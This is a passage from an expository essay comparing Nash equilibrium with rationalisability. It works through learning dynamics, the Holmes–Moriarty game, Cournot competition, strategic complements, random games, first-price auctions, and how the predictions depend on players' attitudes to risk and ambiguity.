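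This objection is much weaker where a convention is well established. In a country where everyone drives on the right, drivers know what other drivers expect and that few of them want a crash, which is close to what the two-player theorem requires. They know each other's beliefs because of the convention, which arose from history and not from anyone's reasoning.

Bernheim also doubts that repeating a game would lead players to its equilibrium. If they do not realise they are playing again, nothing connects one round to the next. If they do, they are playing a new, larger game, and their choices in each round need not be an equilibrium of the original one.

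Nash's doctoral thesis contains a possible reply. The essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes his "mass-action" interpretation, in which players are repeatedly drawn at random from large populations. They need not understand the game or reason about each other, as long as they gather evidence about how well each strategy does. Players carry this evidence from one round to the next, but they have little reason to treat the whole series as one big game because they will probably never meet the same opponent again.

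Evolutionary game theory formalises this idea, most famously in the replicator dynamics, where a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. If xᵢ is the share that uses strategy i, πᵢ its payoff and π̄ the average payoff, the share changes at the rate xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄). In the Hawk–Dove game, two hawks get −1 each, two doves get 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. If hawks make up a share h of the population, a hawk earns 2 − 3h on average and a dove earns 1 − h. Hawks earn more than doves when h is below one half and less when it is above, so any population that contains both types moves towards an even split, which is the game's mixed equilibrium.

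In other games, a population may leave an equilibrium or never settle. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose B and nothing otherwise. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching alone, but a few players who choose B will do better than the rest and take over. In some games with the structure of rock-paper-scissors, the population never settles. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives the example of side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three types. Each type beats one of the others, and the number of each type rises and falls in turn.

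These results concern simple learners and do not show that fully rational players would fail to learn. A comment below the essay cites a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, which shows that rational players who repeat a game and update their beliefs approach equilibrium play if none of them initially rules out anything that can actually happen. This is an equilibrium of the repeated game, which fits Bernheim's point that repetition creates a larger game. The condition on initial beliefs is again a restriction that Savage's axioms do not impose. Learning gives equilibrium good support when people have played a game often and play has settled down, but no support when they are playing it for the first time.

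### One belief for all plausible strategies

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, make no assumptions about what players know. They start with a two-player game and all the smaller games formed by removing strategies from it. They define a solution concept as a specification of which strategies are plausible in each of these games, then ask what follows if the concept meets certain conditions.

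One condition on a solution concept, called inheritance, is that plausible strategies stay plausible when implausible ones are removed. If the concept also requires every plausible strategy to be a best response to some belief, it can allow only rationalisable strategies, and rationalisability is the most permissive concept that meets both conditions. The argument follows the rounds of elimination, with inheritance taking the place of common knowledge of rationality. Every plausible strategy survives the first round because it is a best response to some belief. By inheritance, it stays plausible in the smaller game that remains, so it is also a best response there and survives the second round, and so on.

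The conditions lead to equilibrium if the second is changed slightly to require that a single belief justify all of a player's plausible strategies. Let S be the row player's plausible strategies and T the column player's. If we remove every column outside T but keep all the rows, the strategies in S are still plausible by inheritance, so they are all best responses to one belief about the columns in T. If we instead remove only the rows outside S, the strategies in T are all best responses to one belief about the rows in S. These two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium, since each puts weight only on best responses to the other.

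The plausible strategies therefore include every strategy that this equilibrium uses, and all of them are best responses to it. For almost all payoffs, an equilibrium uses all the best responses to it, so the plausible strategies are exactly the ones it uses. In the four-by-four game, strategies a1 and a3 are each a best response to some belief, but never to the same one. Any concept that meets the stronger conditions can allow only a2 and b2 in this game.

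In a coordination game with several equilibria, the conditions do not determine which one the players reach. In some other games, no solution concept can satisfy both conditions. Brandl and Brandt construct this example, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 1, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
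| **Row 4** | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 0 |

Without row 4, elimination leaves only row 1 and column 1. Without row 3, it leaves only row 2 and column 2. If both rows are removed, inheritance requires columns 1 and 2 both to be plausible in the remaining game, so one belief about rows 1 and 2 must justify them both. The two columns have the same expected payoff only if row 1 has probability 0.4. Each then yields 1.2, but column 3 yields 1.4, so neither is a best response. The two conditions therefore contradict each other even though the full game has only one Nash equilibrium, which mixes rows 3 and 4 with columns 1 and 2. Rationalisability, by contrast, meets its own two conditions in every game.

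The result is strongest for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Almost every such game has exactly one equilibrium, as does every smaller game inside it. Exactly one concept then meets both conditions, and it allows the strategies used in equilibrium without specifying how often players use them. The theorem does not extend to three or more players, for the same reasons that Aumann and Brandenburger assumed a common prior.

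Whether one belief should justify all of a player's plausible strategies depends on what "plausible" means. If it means everything she might do given what she now believes, the condition is natural, since she has only one belief. But an analyst who does not know what she believes has to allow for several possible beliefs, and has no reason to expect one of them to justify every plausible strategy. Rationalisability fits the analyst's situation, while the single-belief condition assumes that how each player sees the other is already settled.

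The same issue arises in an earlier result that compares different games. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023) proves that Nash equilibrium is the only concept that always gives an answer and meets three conditions. First, duplicating a strategy must make no real difference. Second, if one of a player's strategies beats all the others whatever the opponents do, it must have some chance of being played. Third, if players would behave the same way in each of two games, they must be willing to behave that way when a coin toss after they have chosen decides which game counts. Refinements of equilibrium, which allow only some equilibria, always break at least one of these conditions.

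Rationalisability violates the coin-toss requirement, that a profile of play allowed in each of two games should also be allowed when a coin toss decides between them. In the first of two games, Top pays the row player 0 against Left and 4 against Right, while Bottom pays 2 against Left and 0 against Right. In the second game, the columns are swapped. The column player always gets 0, so either column is possible, and Bottom is rationalisable in both games. But if a coin toss decides between the games, Top has an expected payoff of 2 and Bottom only 1, whatever the column player does. To choose Bottom, the row player would need to give Left a probability of at least ⅔ in the first game and at most ⅓ in the second. It is not irrational to expect different behaviour in different games, so the failure counts against rationalisability only if we want one profile of play, with one set of beliefs,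 to carry over from game to game.

### Best responses to all predictions or to some

Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, claim that Nash's theory has the better foundation even for a game that people play only once. They consider two-player games in which each player chooses a single strategy. In their account, both theories require players to predict each other by the same principle they use to decide. The only difference they identify is that Nash's theory requires a player's decision to be a best response to all her predictions about the other player, while rationalisability requires it to be a best response only to some of them.

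The stricter "for all" requirement works well in what Nash called a solvable game. A game is solvable if it has an equilibrium and every combination of equilibrium strategies is an equilibrium. Any game with exactly one equilibrium, such as the prisoner's dilemma, is solvable. In a solvable game, the largest sets of decisions that meet the requirement are the players' equilibrium strategies. Players who know the payoffs and reason well can work out these strategies alone.

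The Battle of the Sexes is not solvable, since (A, a) and (B, b) are equilibria but (A, b) is not. Hu and Kaneko accept that players then need something more, such as a social norm or an outcome that stands out. They do not count this as a failure, because the theory shows where reasoning from the payoffs is enough and where it has to stop. They hold that a theory needs sound conceptual foundations before anyone asks how much it predicts.

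Their main objection to rationalisability is that it lets a player pick a convenient prediction for no reason and suppose that her opponent does the same. They think this fails to respect him as an independent decision-maker, because if several choices are open to him, she has no right to settle on the one that suits her. They also see a double standard, because the theorist considers everything each player might do, while the player considers only some of what her opponent might do.

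A defender of rationalisability can reply that "for some" describes what the analyst does not know. The player already has a belief and plays a best response to it, rather than searching for a belief that would excuse her choice. The analyst cannot see her belief, so he lists every choice that some belief would justify. Ordinary decision theory does not require a choice to be best in every case either. Suppose one strategy pays 4 against Left and 1 against Right, another pays 1 against Left and 4 against Right, and a third pays 3 against both. A player who thinks Left and Right equally likely should choose the third, though it is not the best response to either. Standard rationalisability allows this choice. The "for all" requirement would exclude it, as would the version of rationalisability that Hu and Kaneko discuss, in which players are always certain of what will happen.

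The restriction to single strategies also affects their comparison in a game where both players get 5 if they both choose their first strategies. If only one does, both lose 2, and if neither does, they play a matching game for stakes of 1. All nine outcomes are rationalisable, and (5, 5) is the only equilibrium in single strategies. But there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses evenly between the other two strategies. Both then expect 0, and either would lose 2 by switching to the first strategy. Once we allow mixtures, equilibrium, like rationalisability, rules out none of the six strategies.

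Both sides put foundations before prediction, so they disagree about what makes a good foundation. Hu and Kaneko are right that rationalisability does not explain where a player's beliefs come from. But Savage's theory does not explain this for any other decision either, and the "for all" requirement explains it only in solvable games.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Hammond considers a case in which none of these routes helps much. It comes from a Conan Doyle story that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used as an example. Sherlock Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, hoping to escape to the Continent, and sees his enemy Professor Moriarty on the platform. Moriarty will hire a special train and overtake him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, so each man must choose between Canterbury and Dover without knowing the other's choice. If they choose the same place, Moriarty catches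 Holmes, who gets −100. Holmes gets 50 if he reaches Dover while Moriarty waits at Canterbury, and 0 if he gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. Moriarty's payoffs are the negatives of Holmes's.

Both choices are rationalisable for both men. In the only equilibrium, Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6 and Moriarty stops there with probability 0.4, which gives Holmes a 52% chance of escape. In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's special train go past. Hammond questions whether anyone can say that Holmes did no better than 52%. Holmes may have predicted that Moriarty would hurry to Dover to cut off the quickest escape, expecting to catch Holmes later if he took a slower route.

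Brandl and Brandt's conditions apply to this game but rule out no strategies, because the equilibrium uses all four. The "for all" requirement is no guide either unless the men randomise, because no pair of single strategies is an equilibrium. Their beliefs form an equilibrium only if Holmes thinks the probability that Moriarty will stop at Canterbury is exactly 0.4. If he thinks it is any lower, he should get off at Canterbury.

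An older argument for the equilibrium mixture requires no beliefs about Moriarty. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6, his expected payoff is −40 whatever Moriarty does, and no other strategy guarantees him as much. That is a good reason to randomise if he has no idea what Moriarty will do or fears that Moriarty can work out his strategy, but a poor one if he has grounds for a prediction, as he seems to have had.

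Hammond finds a Nash equilibrium plausible when the players have good reason to share the expectations behind it. Otherwise, he sees no more reason to expect it than any other combination of rationalisable strategies. Drivers who have always kept to the right have such a reason. Holmes and Moriarty do not, because they choose only once and cannot discuss the choice, and each wants the other to predict him wrongly.

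## How much does rationalisability leave open?

How much precision an analyst loses by not assuming correct beliefs depends on the game. With Holmes and Moriarty the loss is total, because common belief in rationality rules out nothing that either man might do. The analyst loses nothing in the three-by-three game solved earlier, where elimination leaves only the equilibrium. In models of competition between firms, a small change to the game can move it from one extreme to the other.

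### When a third firm enters

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, as in the duopoly described earlier. After rescaling, the price is 1 − Q, where Q is total output, and firms again have no costs. (If Q exceeds 1, the price is negative, as if firms had to pay someone to take the surplus away.) A firm that produces q while its rivals produce T in total earns q(1 − q − T). Its best output is (1 − T)/2, or zero if T is more than 1. A firm that is unsure of T can use the expected value of T in the same formula.

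With two firms, elimination works as it did before the rescaling. The first round leaves outputs from 0 to the monopoly output of ½, and each later round halves the range until only the equilibrium output of ⅓ remains.

With three firms, the first round again leaves outputs from 0 to ½. But a firm's two rivals may then produce as much as 1 between them, and the best response to a total of 1 is to produce nothing. Later rounds therefore eliminate no outputs. Every output from 0 to ½ is rationalisable, although in the only equilibrium each firm produces ¼.

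The two markets differ because uncertainty about each rival's output adds up. In both, a firm cuts its output by half of any increase it expects in its rivals' total output, T. Suppose the outputs still possible for each firm span a range of width w. With one rival, T also spans w, so the firm's best responses span only w/2. With two rivals, T spans 2w and the best responses span w, so another round of reasoning doesn't narrow the range.

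A firm can defend producing ½ if it expects both rivals to produce nothing and supposes that each of them expects the other two firms to produce ½ each. Bernheim showed that outputs from 0 to ½ also remain rationalisable with more than three firms, but noted that extreme outputs require extreme and perhaps improbable beliefs. Less extreme beliefs still support considerable variation in output. Producing 0.3 is the best response if each rival produces 0.2, and producing 0.2 is the best response if each rival produces 0.3.

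Rationalisability leaves open whether the three firms make a profit or a loss. In equilibrium, they sell ¾ in total at a price of ¼, and each earns 1/16. But if each firm expects the other two to produce nothing, all three produce ½, the price falls to −½ and each loses ¼.

However, the three-firm market is a borderline case. Suppose producing q costs cq²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The best response becomes (1 − T)/(2 + c), and with three firms each round multiplies the range of surviving outputs by 2/(2 + c). This factor is less than one for any positive c, so elimination leaves a single output. The table gives the outputs that survive each round, with c = 1 in the last column.

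| Round | Two firms, no costs | Three firms, no costs | Three firms, rising costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.111 to 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.111 to 0.259 |
| 4 | 0.313 to 0.375 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.160 to 0.259 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 |

If c is only 0.1, each round narrows the range by less than 5%, and it takes about 14 rounds to halve it. Elimination still eventually leaves one output, but only if firms reason through far more levels than seems realistic.

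### Several equilibria, or an unstable one

Bernheim studied smooth games, in which strategies vary continuously and each player has a single best response that changes smoothly with the others' choices. He proved that such a game has a continuum of rationalisable strategies if it has more than one equilibrium. The same is true if the process described earlier, in which players repeatedly choose a best response to what the others did last time, magnifies small departures from an equilibrium, or if from some starting point it never settles down to equilibrium play. In the three-firm market without costs, the process never settles if all three firms start at zero, because they all switch to ½, then back to zero, and so on for ever. Two firms that start at zero move to ½, then ¼, then ⅜, and gradually approach ⅓.

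The reason two equilibria produce a continuum is easiest to see when each player's strategy is a number. If we draw a straight line between the two equilibria and replace each point on it with the players' best responses to that point, we get a curve. The curve is unbroken because best responses change smoothly, and it still joins the two equilibria because each is a best response to itself. Every point on the curve survives the first round of elimination. Repeating the step on this curve gives another unbroken curve between the same two equilibria, whose points survive the second round, and so on. Every strategy between a player's two equilibrium strategies therefore survives every round. For example, if two firms are in equilibrium when both charge 5 and when both charge 10, either firm can rationally charge 7.

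Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni (2009) study economies with a continuum of people, none of whom can noticeably affect the overall outcome. They prove that the set of rationalisable overall outcomes is convex, so if two levels of a total such as output are rationalisable, every level between them is too.

Bernheim also found a condition that guarantees a single rationalisable strategy for each player. Write f(s) for the players' best responses to a profile s, and d for the distance between two profiles. The condition for a game with n players is that

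d(f(s), f(s′)) < d(s, s′)/√(n − 1)

for every two different profiles s and s′. With two players, this means that best responses always differ by less than the profiles that prompted them. With more players they must differ by less still, because each player may be uncertain about several opponents at once. The Cournot duopoly meets the condition, since taking best responses halves distances. The three-firm market with c = 1 also meets it, because distances shrink to at most ⅔ of their original size and the limit is 1/√2, or about 0.71. With c = 0.1 the condition fails, yet elimination still leaves one output, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

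Bernheim called multiplicity a severe problem because he thought a game would rarely have a single equilibrium that was also stable enough. But he also showed that a game that comfortably meets his condition for a single rationalisable outcome still meets it after a small change in how players respond, so such games are not just isolated exceptions. His verdict concerns the number of rationalisable strategies, not how far apart they are, and a continuum of prices between 5 and 5.01 would be harmless for most purposes.

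### When players want to move together

In Cournot competition, a firm wants to produce less when its rivals produce more. In many other games, called games of strategic complements, a player has more reason to choose a higher strategy when the others do. For example, a shop can usually charge more when its competitors raise their prices, and a depositor has more reason to withdraw her money when others are withdrawing theirs. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) proved in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* that the highest and lowest rationalisable strategies in such games are equilibrium strategies.

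To prove this, suppose all of a player's opponents choose their highest strategies, and let b be her best response (the highest one, if there are several). Any strategy above b does worse than b. If her opponents choose lower strategies, moving up from b becomes even less attractive. So b does better than every higher strategy whatever her opponents do, and the first round eliminates everything above it. The same argument gives each player a ceiling, and the next round starts from these ceilings. They never rise from one round to the next, and they approach a limit. With continuous payoffs, the strategies at the limit are best responses to one another, so they form an equilibrium. The same reasoning from the lowest strategies up gives the lowest equilibrium. Neither equilibrium can be eliminated, so these bounds are exact.

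Suppose two shops charge prices between 0 and 6, have no costs, and each sell 12 − 2p + r units, where p is the shop's own price and r its rival's. The best response to r is 3 + r/4. Each round of elimination removes the prices that are not a best response to any belief about the rival's remaining prices. The first round leaves prices from 3 to 4.5, the second 3.75 to 4.125, and the third about 3.94 to 4.03. Only the equilibrium price of 4 survives every round. Whenever a game of strategic complements has just one pure equilibrium, only that equilibrium survives elimination, and the game has no mixed equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts apply this result to price competition with several standard demand functions, including linear ones.

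The theorem also helps to explain why a third firm matters so much in Cournot competition. Milgrom and Roberts credit Xavier Vives with the observation that a duopoly becomes a game of strategic complements if we reverse the order of one firm's strategies, so that producing less counts as a higher strategy. That firm then chooses a higher strategy when its rival produces more. Reversing the order doesn't work with three firms, because at least two must have their strategies ordered in the same direction, and each of those two still wants to produce less when the other produces more.

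When there are several equilibria, the bounds may be far apart. Milgrom and Roberts admit that in some games they are "so wide that our result is of little help". Slight uncertainty about payoffs can narrow such a range to one strategy, though which one depends on the kind of uncertainty. Rationalisability and equilibrium can also give the same bounds but different predictions. The Battle of the Sexes is a game of strategic complements if we rank B above A and b above a. Its lowest equilibrium is (A, a) and its highest is (B, b), so both concepts give the same bounds. But rationalisability also allows (A, b) and (B, a), where the players fail to coordinate, while no pure equilibrium does. An analyst therefore loses nothing by dropping equilibrium if she wants only the highest and lowest possible price in a market, but may lose a lot if she wants to know whether the firms' prices will be compatible.

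### How often does elimination solve a game?

A game is dominance solvable if repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves each player with one strategy, in which case rationalisability and equilibrium make the same prediction. In *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021) measured how rare this is in two-player games with random payoffs, where every ranking of a player's options is equally likely. They counted a strategy as dominated only if a single other strategy beats it, not if only a mixture of strategies does.

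A random two-by-two game is dominance solvable with probability ¾. The probability falls to about 35% if one player has two options and the other has ten, and to below 5% if each has seven. When both players have ten options, the solvable games take more than seven rounds of elimination on average. In most larger games no strategy can be eliminated at all, because one strategy is rarely better than another whatever the opponent does. The probability of this is ¼ for a given pair of strategies if the opponent has two options, but only about 1 in 1,000 if he has ten.

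Elimination is more useful when one player has far fewer options than the other. If one player has two options and the other has 1,000, only seven or eight of the 1,000 survive on average, but the game is still unlikely to be dominance solvable.

Pei and Takahashi (2019), in *Rationalizable strategies in random games*, show that rationalisability rarely rules anything out in large random two-player games, even when mixtures can eliminate strategies. As the number of strategies grows, the probability that all of them are rationalisable approaches one, under a mild condition on how the payoffs are distributed. A random game with 100 strategies for each player has 10,000 outcomes, and on average only one of them is a pure equilibrium. Equilibrium is therefore far more precise in these games, while rationalisability allows every outcome and so gains no support when the observed outcome is consistent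 with it.

Much of this permissiveness comes from letting players be unsure what the other will do. If each player had to be certain, the number of rationalisable strategies in Pei and Takahashi's symmetric games would grow only with the square root of the total number of strategies.

Economists do not choose their models at random. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), a survey, describes games of strategic complements as useful in all fields of economics, but this kind of structure does not guarantee a solution. Alon and colleagues also simulated games in which a player's best response never falls when the opponent's strategy rises, a weaker condition than Milgrom and Roberts use. These games were solvable somewhat more often than other random games, but less than 2% of the time when each player had eight options. Among 86 three-by-three games from laboratory experiments, the solvable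 share was lower than among random games of the same size.

### Bidding in a first-price auction

In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Bidding less raises a bidder's profit if she wins but lowers her chance of winning, so her best bid depends on what she expects the others to bid. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalizable bidding in first-price auctions*, worked out which bids are rationalisable.

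Their simplest case has two bidders. Each knows her own value for the object, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, each bids half her value. Battigalli and Siniscalchi keep common belief in rationality but drop the assumption that bidders predict each other's bidding correctly. They also assume that bidders expect any positive bid to have some chance of winning, and that this is common belief. Without this restriction, a bidder who was certain she would lose could bid more than the object was worth to her.

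For a bidder whose value is 0.8, the first round rules out bids of 0.8 or more. In the second round, she realises that her opponent will also bid less than his value. If she bids 0.4, she is therefore sure to win whenever his value is below 0.4, which gives her an expected profit of at least 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A bid of b cannot earn her more than 0.8 − b even if it always wins, so she should not bid more than 0.64. For a bidder with value s, the second-round limit is s − s²/4. Later rounds lower the limit a little further, to about 0.62 for a value of 0.8.

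Every positive bid below the final limit is rationalisable. Our bidder can justify bidding 0.6 if she thinks her opponent bids close to his own limit when his value is low and just under 0.6 when it is high. A slightly lower bid would then lose much more often. She can justify bidding 0.05 if she thinks he nearly always bids just under 0.05. The equilibrium bid of 0.4 is well inside this range.

Rationalisability still rules out some bids here, since everyone bids less than her value. The largest share of her value that a bidder can offer also falls as her value rises. A bidder with a value of 0.8 offers at most about 77% of it, while one with a value of 0.1 may offer 95%.

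The loss of precision matters most for the seller. Revenue equivalence, a well-known result in auction theory, implies that a first-price auction raises the same amount on average as a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. In this example both raise ⅓ in equilibrium. Under Battigalli and Siniscalchi's assumptions, bidders in a second-price auction still bid their true values, so it still raises ⅓. But a first-price auction could raise almost nothing, or more than 5/12. Revenue equivalence therefore depends on bidders having correct beliefs as well as being rational.

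Bidders may not acquire those beliefs from experience. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that bidders usually see only each other's bids, not the values behind them, which makes it hard to learn how an opponent's bid depends on his value. Bidders facing a new auction design have had no chance to learn this.

The range is much narrower in large auctions with a minimum step between bids. Dekel and Wolinsky (2003), in *Rationalizable outcomes of large private-value first-price discrete auctions*, show that with a fixed set of possible bids and enough bidders, each bidder has to choose the highest bid below her value, given a condition on what bidders believe about one another's values. For example, the lowest possible bid can win only if everyone else makes it too. With many bidders, each would then have only a small chance of winning, whereas a bid one step higher would win outright. Battigalli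 and Siniscalchi regard their own analysis as a good approximation when the step is small and there are not very many bidders, which they think is true of most experiments and many real auctions.

The cost of dropping equilibrium therefore varies even among auctions. The table compares the main cases.

| Game | What equilibrium allows | What rationalisability allows | Cost of dropping equilibrium |
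|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-solvable games, such as the Cournot duopoly | One outcome | The same outcome | Nothing |
| Strategic complements with one pure equilibrium | One outcome | The same outcome | Nothing |
| Strategic complements with several equilibria | Only the equilibria | The same highest and lowest strategies, often with others between them and mismatches | Something |
| Bernheim's four-by-four game | One outcome | Nine of the sixteen outcomes | Something |
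| First-price auction with two bidders | Half the bidder's value | Any positive bid up to a limit above half her value | Something, often a lot |
| Cournot competition with three firms and no costs | ¼ each | Anything up to the monopoly output of ½ | Everything except the upper limit |
| Holmes and Moriarty | One pair of probabilities | Every outcome | Everything |
| Large two-player games with random payoffs | One pure equilibrium on average | Almost always every outcome | Everything |

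## How far do the predictions depend on the theory of individual choice?

All the predictions so far depend on the assumption that players maximise expected payoff under a single probability distribution, as Savage's axioms require. Epstein (1997), in *Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium*, suggests that many economists see avoiding cycles in preferences, or preferring an option that always pays more, as more basic to rationality than satisfying all of Savage's axioms. If rationalisability follows from a theory of rational choice, a weaker theory should lead to a weaker solution concept.

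### One procedure for many theories of choice

Epstein keeps the elimination procedure but changes what counts as a best response. He starts with a class of preferences that a rational player might have. In each round, a strategy survives if it is the best choice under some preference in the class that gives no weight to the opponent's eliminated strategies. Under such a preference, the player is indifferent between any two options that differ only when the opponent plays an eliminated strategy. In a finite game, some strategies always survive, and the order of elimination doesn't affect which ones.

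If the class contains only expected-utility preferences, the result is standard rationalisability. A second class allows for aversion to ambiguity, as in Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because red and black would both have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn. A player with "multiple priors" has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and values each option by its lowest expected payoff across the set. The weakest theory Epstein considers is monotonicity, which requires only that a player prefer one option to another if it pays more whatever happens.

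For each of these theories, Epstein proves that the surviving strategies are exactly those that players can choose if they conform to the theory and this is common knowledge. Tan and Werlang's theorem for finite games is the special case in which the theory is expected utility. Players who violate Savage's axioms may not have probabilistic beliefs, so Epstein uses preferences to describe what they think of each other. Each player has preferences over bets on the opponent's strategy, then over bets on the opponent's strategy and preferences together, and so on.

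The three-by-three game solved earlier shows how much the predictions can depend on the theory of individual choice. This table omits Right because Left always gives the column player a higher payoff, so even monotonicity eliminates Right.

| | Left | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

Under expected utility only (Top, Left) survives, because an even mixture of Top and Middle dominates Bottom, and removing Bottom leads to the other removals. Suppose instead that the row player thinks the probability of Left could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and judges each action by its lowest expected payoff. That payoff is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for both Top and Middle, so she prefers Bottom, which always pays 1. If she might play Bottom, the column player can have good reason to play Centre, and if he might play Centre, she can have good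 reason to play Middle. All six outcomes are then rationalisable. Epstein's own example has the same all-or-nothing structure.

A little ambiguity does not cause this, because Bottom is a best response only if the row player's range includes everything from ⅓ to ⅔. Epstein also studies players whose distributions can differ by at most a fixed ε in the probability they give to any event. In this game, the prediction stays at (Top, Left) until ε reaches ⅓.

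His general test for multiple priors resembles the test for strict dominance. Write g(a, s) for the payoff from strategy a when the opponent plays s. Strategy a* is never a best response exactly when there are weights α(a) and β(a) on the player's other strategies, with each set of weights adding up to 1, such that

Σₐ minₛ [α(a) g(a, s) − β(a) g(a*, s)] > 0.

The condition takes a separate minimum for each alternative, because the player may judge each option by a different distribution from her set. This makes it harder to meet than ordinary dominance by a mixture, which takes a single minimum over the whole sum, so fewer strategies are eliminated.

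The row player could toss a coin between Top and Middle. This gives an expected payoff of 1.5 against both Left and Centre, which seems to remove the ambiguity. Epstein credits Peter Klibanoff with showing that if players with multiple priors can randomise, the same strategies survive as under expected utility. Epstein rules out randomising, partly because people rarely make decisions that way. He also argues that the value of the toss depends on how the player pictures it. If she imagines the coin landing first, she sees herself ending up with either Top or Middle, each worth 0.9 to her, so the toss is also worth only 0.9.

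### Attitudes to risk and ambiguity

Bottom can also be sensible for someone who obeys all of Savage's axioms. The payoffs so far have been utilities, which already reflect a player's attitude to risk. Suppose instead that they are dollars and that the row player values c dollars at √c. If she thinks Left and Centre are equally likely, Top and Middle each give her an expected utility of about 0.87, and Bottom gives her 1. She chooses Bottom whenever she puts the probability of Left between about 0.42 and 0.58.

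*A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) uses the same three options, with smaller stakes, to illustrate the general result that the more risk-averse a player is, the more strategies are a best response to some belief. Weinstein (2016) independently proved in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* that the set of rationalisable strategies grows with risk aversion and shrinks when players like risk.

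Although risk aversion makes Top and Middle less attractive, a player who is nearly certain of Left will still choose Top however much she dislikes risk. Risk aversion therefore narrows the range of beliefs that support Top but never eliminates it, and it can make Bottom the best choice under some beliefs. The proof compares a strategy with a mixture that dominates it. Against any given choice by the opponent, the mixture is a lottery and the strategy pays a fixed amount. If a risk-averse player prefers the lottery, so does anyone who minds risk less. A mixture that dominates a strategy for the more risk-averse player therefore also dominates it for the less risk-averse one, so greater risk aversion can only reduce the number of dominated strategies. Weinstein shows that the rationalisable set reaches a limit as players become extremely risk-averse or extremely risk-loving, and gives an elimination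 procedure for each limit.

Battigalli and colleagues prove a similar result for ambiguity. In their model, a player assigns probabilities to several possible probability distributions and dislikes options whose expected payoff varies between them. The more she dislikes this variation, the more strategies are again allowed. The pattern does not hold for a player who looks only at the worst case among the opponent's choices she thinks possible. Suppose the row player has a fourth option that pays 0.9 against Left and 2.5 against Centre. At even odds its expected payoff is 1.7, the highest of the four, and it remains justifiable at every finite level of ambiguity aversion in their model. But the worst-case player never chooses it. If she thinks both Left and Centre are possible, she prefers Bottom, and if she is certain of one of them, she prefers Top or Middle.

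Pure equilibria are less sensitive to risk attitudes because they depend only on how players rank the outcomes. The original game's only pure equilibrium is (Top, Left), whatever the players' attitudes to risk. But with square-root utility, the game also has two mixed equilibria. The row player mixes equally between Bottom and Top in one, and between Bottom and Middle in the other.

### When players know only each other's rankings

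Standard rationalisability assumes that players know each other's utility functions but not each other's beliefs. In 1993, Tilman Börgers proposed a version in which players know only how the others rank the outcomes. A strategy is then justifiable if some belief, combined with some utility function that fits the ranking, makes it a best response. Bottom is justifiable because its payoff lies between the best and the worst, so a sufficiently risk-averse player would choose it.

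Börgers found a test that uses only players' rankings of outcomes. It eliminates a strategy if, for every set of the opponent's strategies, some other single strategy is never worse on that set and sometimes better. This test is slightly stricter than monotonicity. Suppose x pays 1 against Left and 2 against Centre, y pays 2 and 0, and z pays 1 and 1. Neither x nor y always beats z, so monotonicity allows z. But a player who gives Centre any chance prefers x to z, and one who is certain of Left prefers y to z, so no combination of probabilities and utilities justifies z. Epstein shows that the same strategies survive if players assign probabilities to their opponents' strategies but need not maximise expected utility.

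| What "rational" means | What eliminates a strategy | Outcomes left in the game above |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with payoffs as utilities | A mixture that always pays more | 1 |
| Expected utility, with only rankings known | On every set of the opponent's strategies, a single strategy that is never worse and sometimes better | 6 |
| Multiple priors, without randomising | The test with a separate minimum for each alternative | 6 |
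| Monotonicity | A single strategy that always pays more | 6 |

*Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) extends Börgers's approach to games in which players move in turn. Guarino suggests that experimenters could use it to test whether people's choices are rational without making assumptions about their attitudes to risk. Measuring those attitudes separately may not help, because people may treat the risks in a game differently from those in a lottery.

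### Weak dominance and caution

Rationalisability rules out fewer strategies under weaker theories of choice, but more if players are required to be cautious. In Machina's game, where the player who names the lower positive integer wins, every number is rationalisable. Yet 1 weakly dominates 50, because it does better against every number up to 50 and equally well against anything higher.

Bernheim pointed out that Nash equilibrium can also permit weakly dominated choices, as in the earlier game where both players choosing A is an equilibrium although only B can yield a positive payoff. His remedy, perfect rationalisability, requires players to choose every strategy with at least some tiny probability, as if by mistake, and then lets these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. In Machina's game only 1 survives, because any chance that the opponent names a low number makes 1 strictly better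 than the rest.

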